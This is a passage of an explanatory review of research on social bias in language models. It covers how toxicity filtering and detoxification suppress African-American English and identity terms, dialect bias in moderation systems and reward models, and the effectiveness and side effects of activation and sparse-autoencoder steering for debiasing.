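| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 2.34 | 3.81 | 0.05 |

A different model is fairest on each measure, but the toxicity column means little because fewer than 0.5% of the texts about either group were toxic. The models produced toxic text more often on prompts from another dataset, HolisticBias, and the measures agreed better there. Gemma 3 had the smallest gender gap on all three. For race, VaultGemma had the smallest gaps on regard and toxicity and nearly tied with Gemma 3 on sentiment.

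Tenorio and colleagues also found that VaultGemma had less stereotyped preferences on StereoSet, which is scored from a model's probabilities, but the text it generated was not consistently fairer. All three models are small and were not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for the large assistants that most people use. Those assistants write toxic text so rarely that an average can hide where it occurs. In HALF's tests, the two smallest Llama models had low toxicity on most prompts but disproportionately high toxicity on a few subjects, including Islam and sewing occupations.

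## Whose language becomes harder to produce when toxicity is suppressed?

A toxicity classifier can give harmless text a high score, especially when the text uses a minority dialect or mentions a minority group. A generation method guided by such a classifier makes this harmless text less likely along with the abuse. Two 2021 studies, one on GPT-2 and the other on a model trained by DeepMind, found that detoxified models became worse at predicting African-American English and text about marginalized groups.

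### Matched tweets in two dialects

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of detoxifying the medium-sized GPT-2. PPLM and GeDi steered the model towards words that a second model rated as non-toxic. Output filtering generated ten continuations and returned the one that PPLM's classifier scored as least toxic. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text to reduce the toxic language it had learned to produce. All four methods relied on the same collection of online comments, labelled by crowdworkers as toxic or not.

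The test data included tweets in African-American English, each paired with a rewrite in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The two versions have the same meaning, so a difference in how well a model predicts them comes from the dialect. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets containing at least one of 26 identity words, such as "gay", "latina" and "muslim". They used Perspective to select non-toxic tweets for both tests. Perspective is itself biased, so it may have removed some of the harmless tweets that a toxicity classifier would suppress most.

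They then measured each detoxified model's perplexity on these human-written tweets. They left out filtering because it acts only on finished texts. Perplexity rose on all three sets of tweets, but least on the non-toxic white-aligned ones. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity words.

The gap also grew with the strength of the intervention. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, ω, the ratio reached almost 400. Perplexity is an average per token, so at that setting a token in an African-American English tweet was typically about 400 times less probable than one in its white-aligned rewrite. A few extremely improbable words can account for much of that average, so not every word necessarily became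 that unlikely. But a model with these predictions would practically never write the tweets. GeDi's default strength of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite, so the main comparison used 0.3.

Each model also continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and text from every method except DAPT was less fluent than GPT-2's.

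Relevance, fluency and style were all worse after prompts in African-American English. The drop was largest for relevance, where annotators preferred GeDi's text only half as often as they did after prompts in white-aligned English. For one tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued the white-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the original African-American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

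Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample. Crowdworkers who don't know a dialect may also be poor judges of its style, although each comparison used two continuations of the same prompt, which should reduce this problem.

### From a biased label to a missing word

Xu and colleagues trace the effect to two faults in the labelled comments. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse (annotation bias). And because a lot of abuse targets minorities, their names appear disproportionately in toxic comments (sampling bias).

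Sampling bias can occur even when every label is correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" appears in 5% of the toxic comments and 1% of the others. The word then appears in five toxic comments and nine harmless ones, so a classifier that used only this word would correctly estimate a 36% chance of toxicity for comments containing it, compared with 10% for comments in general. Real datasets can be far more lopsided. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that 85% of the sentences with neutral words for marginalized groups in HateXplain, a common dataset, were labeled as hate speech.

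The decoding method then applies this association to every candidate word, and GeDi's exponent, ω, magnifies it. Suppose GeDi gives a standard spelling a 0.9 chance of being non-toxic and a dialect spelling of the same word 0.6. With ω at 1, the dialect spelling loses a third of its probability relative to the standard one. With ω at 10, it becomes 58 times less likely, and at 30 about 190,000 times, so a small classifier error can effectively prevent the model from using the dialect spelling.

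The harm also occurs with DAPT, which changes the model's weights rather than the decoding process. DAPT trains the model further on comments selected using biased labels. If those labels filter out harmless dialect along with abuse, the training makes the model less able to produce either. Xu and colleagues expect the same harm from any method that uses biased data to control generated text, including its sentiment.

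Xu and colleagues' experiment can't fully separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of unfamiliar text. They trained the methods on comments but tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the rise in perplexity. Tweets in African-American English may differ more from the comments than white-aligned tweets do.

### Filtering the training data

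Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence against that explanation in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, because one of their methods did not train the language model on a different kind of text. They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained other versions from scratch on the same collection after removing every document above a chosen Perspective score. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

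They also tested PPLM and an output filter. The filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.25 with PPLM, 0.17 with the strictest training filter and 0.05 with the output filter. Combining the two filters reduced it to 0.01.

Welbl and colleagues measured how much detoxification worsened a model's predictions, using loss per token, the natural logarithm of perplexity. As intended, the strictest training filter raised loss more on the most toxic web documents (by 0.9) than on the least toxic (by 0.17). Still, the filtered model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Annotators' ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changed little, by at most four percentage points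 with any of the methods.

The cost also differed between groups:

- The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose more for women.
- Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but the largest increase afterwards.
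- Tweets in African-American English started with a loss of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for white-aligned tweets, and the gap widened.

Filtering thus widened one existing gap and created others. The dialect was already scarce, at 0.07% of C4's documents. Some of the effect may have come from the filtered models having much less text to learn from, which could hurt rare varieties most. A comparison with a model trained on a random 22% of the documents would have helped test this.

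### A filter can hide its damage

Loss can also fail to reveal that a method has suppressed a group. With a version of the output filter that kept the best of several drafts, loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, which looks harmless and even-handed. Welbl and colleagues prove that this is weak evidence. Suppose a filter accepts text x with probability a(x), which is never below ε. If Z is the overall share of texts it accepts, the filtered model's probability for x is

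p(x) = p₀(x) a(x) / Z ≥ ε p₀(x)

because Z can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, shows that loss per token rises by at most (1/n) ln(1/ε).

Consider a filter that accepts every text about men but only one in a hundred about women. If the texts are 100 tokens long, loss on those about women rises by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 per token. Yet relative to its texts about men, the model produces only one hundredth as many texts about women as before. Exact conditioning can cause this same erasure, which is hard to see in the loss because the increase is averaged over tokens. A large difference in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule bias out, so one also has to count how often the model writes about each group.

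### Where people and classifiers disagree

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. These ratings also showed that the methods made text less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, the annotators judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Identity words were unusually common among these false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

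This is expected when a method successfully removes clear abuse. The text that still scores high increasingly consists of the classifier's mistakes, so reducing the score further mostly means removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubt that lowering already low scores would make the text less toxic to people.

They also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts and scored the continuations both ways:

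| | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective), unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability (Perspective), strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human toxicity rating, unfiltered model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human toxicity rating, strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective toxicity scores were higher for continuations of African-American English prompts both before and after filtering, while human ratings were similar for the two dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. That advice is sound, but the human test is too small to show that the dialects were equal. If every prompt carries the same risk, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of individual texts being toxic.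 The human averages come from 100 texts each and have standard errors of two to four points, so a difference that small could easily go undetected.

### Would better labels or classifiers solve it?

Neither team thinks the trade-off is inevitable. Xu and colleagues suggest improving annotation and using training methods that tolerate biased data, though they add that the debiasing methods of the time were far from perfect. Welbl and colleagues expect classifiers with less bias to help.

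Jigsaw spent years working on how its Perspective service treats identity words, and there is some evidence that this helped. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran harmless text about nine identity groups through five moderation services. For each group, they divided the rate of wrong flags by the service's overall rate, or did the same with median scores. Perspective's highest ratio was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people, and most of its ratios were close to 1. The highest ratios for the other four services, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, ranged from 2.35 to 5.05.

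But a classifier can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. In a 2024 audit of five commercial services (Hartmann et al., 2025), Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen, a dataset whose hate speech is mostly implicit, but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% and missed 33.2%. Perspective ranked the texts fairly well, scoring 0.83 where 0.5 is chance, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also raised more false alarms.

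Also, better labels address only annotation bias. In the earlier example with "gay", every label was right, but the classifier still learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Fixing that requires more harmless training text containing the word, or a classifier that uses the word's context.

Context is hardest to read when a community has reclaimed a slur. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the affected communities. They then told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. Its F1 score, which combines how many reclaimed uses it recognised with how often it was right, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and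 Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses might mean that it did get slightly better at this, but it also became more likely to miss abuse.

Developers of a dialect-aware classifier must also decide what it should allow a language model to write. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model belongs to no community, so its text generally shouldn't include reclaimed slurs, even if community members can use them safely. This seems reasonable, with exceptions for uses such as fiction, but it doesn't justify suppressing a dialect's ordinary grammar and spelling, or neutral words like "gay".

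A third option is a joint objective, which reduces toxicity and a group gap together. UDDIA's combined version did this for GPT-2 and had the lowest toxicity and the smallest gaps of the methods in its comparison. But those gaps were between texts about men and women, and the objective does not protect dialects. An objective that held the share of text in each dialect constant would stop any dialect from disappearing entirely, but it could still push the model towards the dialect sentences that the classifier treats as most standard.

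*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes an attempt to train a model to treat tweets in African-American English and standard English equally. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 originally refused 42% of prompts in African-American English and 39% of those in standard English, usually with an objection to judging individuals. After fine-tuning for counterfactual fairness, which aims for the same answer when only the dialect changes, it refused only 5.46% and 2.85%, respectively. The gap shrank slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6, but prompts in African-American English went from being 1.1 times as likely to be refused as those in standard English to 1.9 times as likely.

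### Moderation filters since 2025

Newer moderation systems still penalize identity words. The 2025 audit found that words like "gay" and "jews" were among the strongest causes of false alarms. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. Services differ a lot. Fasching and Lelkes likewise found in *Model-Dependent Moderation* that the choice of system largely determines what counts as hate speech.

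Proebsting and colleagues also found frequent false alarms for text about men and white people, so the pattern isn't simply that minorities lose out. OpenAI's worst ratio, 5.05, was for text about men in the study's generative AI data, which combine film and television summaries with a moderation dataset from OpenAI. Its overall rate of wrong flags on those data was 3%, so it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless texts about men. Text about non-Christian religions had high ratios across services, while text about Christians and straight people generally did not.

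None of the systems Chance and Chang tested agreed reliably with the community's own labels for reclaimed slurs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use, but it was designed to screen requests to chatbots. It also flagged nearly every derogatory use, so it barely distinguished between the two. Most of the systems build on models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

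### Reward models and refusals

The evidence on reward models, which score answers during training and can also choose among drafts, is less consistent. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to translate a standard test into African-American English. On the translated test, all 17 reward models were worse at picking the answer marked as better, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it preferred an answer that gave out a PIN.

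All 17 reward models also scored the standard English answers higher than the translated ones. On human-written pairs, only six scored standard English higher, while nine scored African-American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The lower scores for the translations may therefore be partly due to unnatural wording, since speakers of the dialect had rated them about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts came without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to one.

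*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found that reward models do not penalize African-American English uniformly. They scored words that occur only in African-American English higher than words that occur only in standard English when each stood alone. In full reasoning problems, they penalized the dialect by amounts that varied with the task and the model. Language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately in the dialect. Splitting text into single characters to keep unusual spellings from breaking into odd tokens did not close the accuracy gap.

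Toxicity suppression is probably only one cause of that gap, since African-American English remains rare in training data. But filtering contributes to that rarity. According to earlier research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove the dialect from training collections, where it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. Welbl and colleagues tested the same kind of filtering.

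In their own experiment, Haq and Saldías gave Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL sentence beginnings from BOLD and varied the user's stated identity or dialect. Refusals rose when users said they were Black but fell to nearly zero when the instruction was in African-American English or Singapore English. Answers to dialect users were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models respond to explicit identity words but not to dialect. However, they used only one instruction for each dialect, beginning with "Yo" for African-American English and "Eh" for Singapore English, so the result may depend on those sentences.

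Newer models can still write African-American English when asked. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators judged text that language models wrote in the dialect to be as authentic as transcribed interviews with Black Americans, and did not find it mocking. This is much better than GeDi's garbled continuations, but Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a user writes in the dialect without asking the model to use it. In that case, Mire and colleagues found that reward models still favour replies in standard English.

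## Does steering a model's internal activations have fewer side effects?

GeDi and similar methods penalize individual words, so when their classifier misclassifies a dialect spelling as abuse, the model stops using that spelling. Activation steering intervenes earlier, in the vectors from which the model later computes its word probabilities. If those vectors represented stereotypes separately from dialect, grammar and subject matter, steering could remove the stereotypes without affecting the rest. Tests since 2024 only partly support this. Mild steering has reduced bias on multiple-choice questions with little loss of accuracy. But the gains have carried over poorly to some other bias tests, steering often changes untargeted behavior, and strong steering makes text incoherent.

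### Finding a direction and adding it

Most steering methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents many concepts as directions in its activation space. Moving an activation along one of these directions should then strengthen or weaken that concept.

The commonest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, used 110 pairs of prompts made from BBQ questions. In one pair, both prompts ask whether a 58-year-old or a 28-year-old forgot about a meeting. One prompt ends with the letter for "Not enough information", and the other with the letter for the older person. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at the last token of the unbiased and the biased prompt, the direction is

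v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Whatever the two prompts share cancels out, and averaging removes much of what is specific to a single question. But any difference that appears in every pair remains in v. Here the unbiased prompts always end by declining to choose a person, so v may partly represent "decline to choose" as well as "avoid the stereotype".

While the model runs, the method replaces the activation h at one layer with

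h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, used 300 pairs for each of eight kinds of bias and took the direction along which the differences vary most, instead of their mean. Both teams ended up steering between layers 13 and 15, where a simple classifier could separate biased from unbiased activations well.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any pairs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. People or another model then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is active. Adding a feature's direction to the activations works just as with v. (One can also delete a direction by projection, as A-INLP does and as some methods in Chand and colleagues' audit do.)

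### Why one direction moves others

Adding αv to an activation changes its component along any other unit vector f by α(v · f), which is zero only if v and f are perpendicular. The activation space usually has several thousand dimensions, and it can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than that. Sparse autoencoders, however, have found millions of features in a single model. Some overlap is therefore unavoidable, and its effect grows with α. Later layers can also mix directions that were perpendicular at the steered layer.

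Conditional steering limits the damage by adding v only when it seems necessary. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on the activations:

ŷ = σ(w · a + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ŷ estimates the chance that the activation is unbiased. The method adds v only if ŷ is below 0.5. Otherwise the output distribution is unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by ten points wherever it is applied. The average loss on ordinary questions is then one point if the classifier triggers on a tenth of them, but ten points if it triggers on all of them, the same as without the condition.

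### Gains on the tests that supplied the direction

Siddique and colleagues compared steering with three alternatives on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. CLEAR-Bias uses adversarial prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, and its score is the share of answers that avoid them. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The bias columns are averages over the groups tested.

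| Method | BBQ accuracy | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet ICAT | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 68.5% | 70.6 | 50.7% |
| Instruction to be fair | 61.1% | 73.7% | 67.3 | 34.4% |
| Self-Debias (a variant) | 55.4% | 70.1% | – | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on BBQ | 58.4% | 70.7% | 79.4 | 27.3% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 76.8% | 71.6 | 46.8% |

Steering raised scores by 12.8 points on BBQ and 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias, the largest gains of any method, and lowered MMLU scores the least. On StereoSet it gained one point, while fine-tuning gained nearly nine. The steering directions came from BBQ, which is multiple-choice, and CLEAR-Bias also includes multiple-choice questions. StereoSet compares the probabilities of sentences, so a direction that changes which answer a model picks may have little effect there.

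Religion was an exception to the good results, as steering lowered its ICAT from 87.6 to 83.5. On BBQ's religion questions, steering reached 58.0%, below both the instruction (65.7%) and Self-Debias (62.0%), although Siddique and colleagues state that steering beat both in every case.

The MMLU scores are the best evidence for steering in this study, though some of them look odd. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score nearly to the level of guessing, which suggests severe overfitting. A single sentence asking for fair answers lowered the score by 16 points, far more than one would expect. The comparison probably shows that these particular versions of fine-tuning and instructions were harmful, and is weaker evidence about either method in general.

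Siddique and colleagues also varied the steering strength, α. On validation questions, BBQ accuracy peaked at α = 1.6, where it had risen by 13.6 points and MMLU accuracy had fallen by 3.8. At higher strengths, BBQ accuracy declined too.

### What the trigger adds

Li and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, both with the trigger and with steering always on. Each cell in this table gives BBQ accuracy and then the bias score on ambiguous questions, multiplied by 100.

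| Model | No steering | Always on | Only when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 48.6%, 5.9 | 52.8%, 0.1 | 74.0%, −0.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 71.0%, 13.6 | 62.2%, 0.7 | 90.2%, 1.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62.2%, 10.3 | 59.8%, 2.3 | 73.4%, 3.8 |

Constant steering nearly eliminated measured bias but made Llama 3 and Mistral less accurate. A model that always answered "unknown" would score zero on bias and 50% on accuracy. The results of constant steering are close to this, which suggests that the direction pushes models towards "unknown" even when the context gives the answer. With the trigger, the models kept most of the reduction in bias and became much more accurate.

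However, these accuracies are probably too high, because the classifier was trained on most of the test questions. Li and colleagues built its dataset from all 58,492 BBQ questions, trained it on four fifths of that dataset, and then evaluated on BBQ. On UNQOVER, a different set of questions, Llama 3's accuracy still rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. But UNQOVER's questions are deliberately underspecified, so a model can score well there too by declining to choose.

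The classifier's training data also included MMLU questions, so the losses of at most 0.4 points on MMLU are weak evidence that steering left general ability intact. Accuracy on two sets of science questions that were not in its training data is better evidence, and it changed by at most 0.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text changed by no more than half a point for five of the six models and rose from 34.7 to 36.6 for the other.

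The gains were smaller outside question answering. On CrowS-Pairs, which like StereoSet compares the probabilities of stereotypical and other sentences, the stereotype score fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points from starting values of about 68 to 71. The ideal score is 50. When the models continued 400 prompts about social groups, average regard rose for all six models, but average toxicity also rose for two of them and average sentiment fell for Llama 3. These three measures are averages, so they don't show whether the gaps between groups narrowed.

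*Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time with Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (Ratzlaff, 2025) reports that steering made models that describe images mention protected attributes less often, while sentiment, fluency and accuracy on other tasks stayed about the same. However, this goal is close to a constraint that stays the same in every context, because a model can meet it by not mentioning gender or race even where they are relevant.

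### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined steering with a sparse autoencoder in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The team chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, varied each feature's steering factor between −20 and 20, and measured bias with BBQ and general ability with MMLU and a test of medical questions.

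Between −5 and 5, general ability hardly suffered, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. (The factor is on a scale of its own, so a 5 here isn't comparable with Siddique and colleagues' α of 1.6.)

Steering within the safe range still had side effects on other biases. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. Nobody could have predicted the effect on age bias from the feature's label, but someone who wanted to reduce both biases might use it by turning the feature down.

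A feature's label is an unreliable guide to its effects because it only describes when the feature is active. Steering a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might make a model less biased, more biased, or too quick to identify bias. Political features also had unexpected effects. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%.

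Turning up either of two features, "Neutrality and impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. At a factor of 5, "Multiple perspectives" lowered the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. It kept BBQ accuracy steady, while the neutrality feature may have lowered it slightly.

These results are promising but noisy. Anthropic estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, and all the tests were multiple-choice. In a small comparison on the political questions, prompt instructions had side effects similar to those of feature steering.

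### When the score improves for the wrong reason

A steering method can improve a model's bias score without reducing its bias. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with steering in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

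An aggregate score can hide this difference. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to StereoSet-style questions:

| | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unrelated | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 48 | 32 | 20 | 64 |
| After steering | 57 | 38 | 5 | 76 |

The combined score works like ICAT. Before steering, 80% of the answers are on topic and 60% of those are stereotypical, which gives 80 × 40/50 = 64. After steering, 95% are on topic and the stereotypical share is still 60%, which gives 95 × 40/50 = 76. The score rises by 12 points, but only the separate counts show that the model is no less inclined to stereotype and now gives nine more stereotypical answers per 100.

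The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary a lot along some directions and little along others. This would make the directions for different behaviors overlap more, so steering one behavior would also change others. If this hypothesis is right, it matters a great deal in practice, because nearly every model that people use as an assistant is fine-tuned. Siddique and colleagues and Li and colleagues both steered fine-tuned models. For StereoSet, Siddique and colleagues report only the combined ICAT score, so their one-point gain could come from less stereotyping or from fewer unrelated choices.

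### Coherence and general ability

Studies of steering across a wider range of behaviors have found much larger losses than the bias studies did. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, including personalities and writing styles. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. Average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behavior. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

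Steering strength explains much of this. As Bas and Novak raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 20, the target behavior strengthened and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout, to almost zero at the largest values. An average that includes very strong steering therefore makes the method look worse than it would if well tuned. Still, even moderate steering reduced coherence somewhat in their tests, whereas Anthropic found a range of strengths without side effects.

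They also found that the distance between the positive and negative examples in activation space did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.05). This matters for debiasing because researchers often point to how cleanly biased and unbiased activations separate. Clean separation shows that a classifier can detect the bias, but moving the activations may still fail to remove it.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses sparse autoencoder features to match a plain-language request. The study used 14 requests, such as "be funny" or "be diplomatic and balanced", to steer two Llama models as they answered 171 MMLU questions. A language model rated each answer on a five-point scale for how well it fitted the request and how coherent it was.

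| Model and method | Fit to the request | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| with a prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| with Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| with a prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| with Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. It did the least damage but also changed behavior very little, raising the fit to the request by only 0.02 points on the larger model. A fair comparison would require weakening Auto Steer until it changed behavior as little as the prompt did, then comparing accuracy. The study used only the tool's default strength, so it doesn't show how much accuracy Auto Steer would preserve at a weaker setting. Some of the measured accuracy loss also comes from formatting errors,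 because answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the request. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 24.7% when it was asked to be educational and accessible, but was 60.8% when it was asked to be diplomatic and balanced. The second request is the closest of the 14 to debiasing, and the models were already fairly diplomatic without it. Steering a model towards something it mostly does anyway may have few side effects, which would help explain why the bias studies report such small losses.

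### One kind of bias against another

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three small models and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They tested implicit bias with BBQ, and explicit bias by asking models whether they agreed with toxic statements from ToxiGen about groups.

Steering against bias worked fairly consistently, but the gains stayed below 20% on the study's measure of effectiveness. Siu and colleagues think the models may have had little bias left to remove on these tests. Reasoning was largely unaffected, with average changes below 2%. But steering against bias also changed how often two of the models made things up. In Qwen 2.5, reducing implicit bias could worsen explicit bias.

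No method was best on all three models. Siu and colleagues scored each method by dividing its improvement in bias by the typical size of its changes on everything else. One method scored 7.1 on Gemma 2 and 8.7 on Qwen 2.5 but only 1.4 on Llama 3.1. Another scored 4.1 on Llama 3.1 but below zero on the other two models, where it made bias worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works well on one model will work well on another.

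Siu and colleagues' results for conditional steering seem to contradict FairSteer's. Adding a condition generally improved the balance between intended and unintended effects for other targets, but it did poorly for bias, probably because the trigger fired too often. Siu and colleagues set its threshold using everyday instructions, which look much like questions that test for bias. Li and colleagues trained FairSteer's trigger on tens of thousands of labeled bias questions, many of them from the test itself. In real use, a trigger would have to recognise bias in questions unlike any it had seen, and neither study shows that a trigger can do this.

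Siu and colleagues did reduce side effects with a simpler safeguard, which by default discarded any direction that changed next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, side effects across the study's targets often more than doubled. *DSO*, which also caps the divergence, assumes that users differ in how much performance they would give up for less bias, which is a reason to leave the steering strength adjustable.

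### Can steering avoid the directions that matter?

COAST, a method that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, looks for the least disruptive way to reach a given amount of steering. Let h be the original activation and x the new one, both scaled to length one, and let d be the target direction. The method solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h) subject to d · x = α and ‖x‖ = 1

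The matrix Σ measures how strongly the model's activations on ordinary text use each direction. A change along a heavily used direction carries a larger penalty than one along a rarely used direction.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for fairness, medicine and formality, and starts at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Raising fairness to 0.6 while keeping the activation's length at one means the other two must shrink. Shrinking them in proportion gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If Σ weights medicine at 9 and formality at 1, the damage to these two is 9 × 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.16. Keeping medicine at 0.6 and reducing only formality gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), with damage of 0.07. The lowest possible damage is slightly less than that, and reaching it requires reducing medicine very slightly.

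The damage measure seems to track lost accuracy. On a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks tested. At equal steering success, COAST had an accuracy advantage of up to 20% over plain addition, and it slowed the model by at most 4%.

However, most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant. Slerp, an older technique, also rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, but it ignores Σ and so shrinks everything in proportion. Averaged over all strengths, COAST's accuracy was within about 0.3 points of Slerp's on all four models, and its steering success was within about two points. Switching from adding vectors directly to rotating would be a simple improvement, but weighting by Σ has added little so far. Nguyen and colleagues did not test either technique on social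 bias.

### Can anyone predict the side effects?

If side effects are unavoidable, it would help to know them in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common they are. They steered three models, two of them from Google's Gemma 3 family, towards about 50 behaviors each. A language model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors, from coding habits to creative writing.

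Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Adding a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007, so these effects come from the content of the steering directions, not just from disturbing the model.

Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. This could easily distort a test of debiasing. Akyürek and colleagues found that the measured toxicity gap between texts about women and men grew with text length, so a steering direction that only shortens answers might appear to reduce bias.

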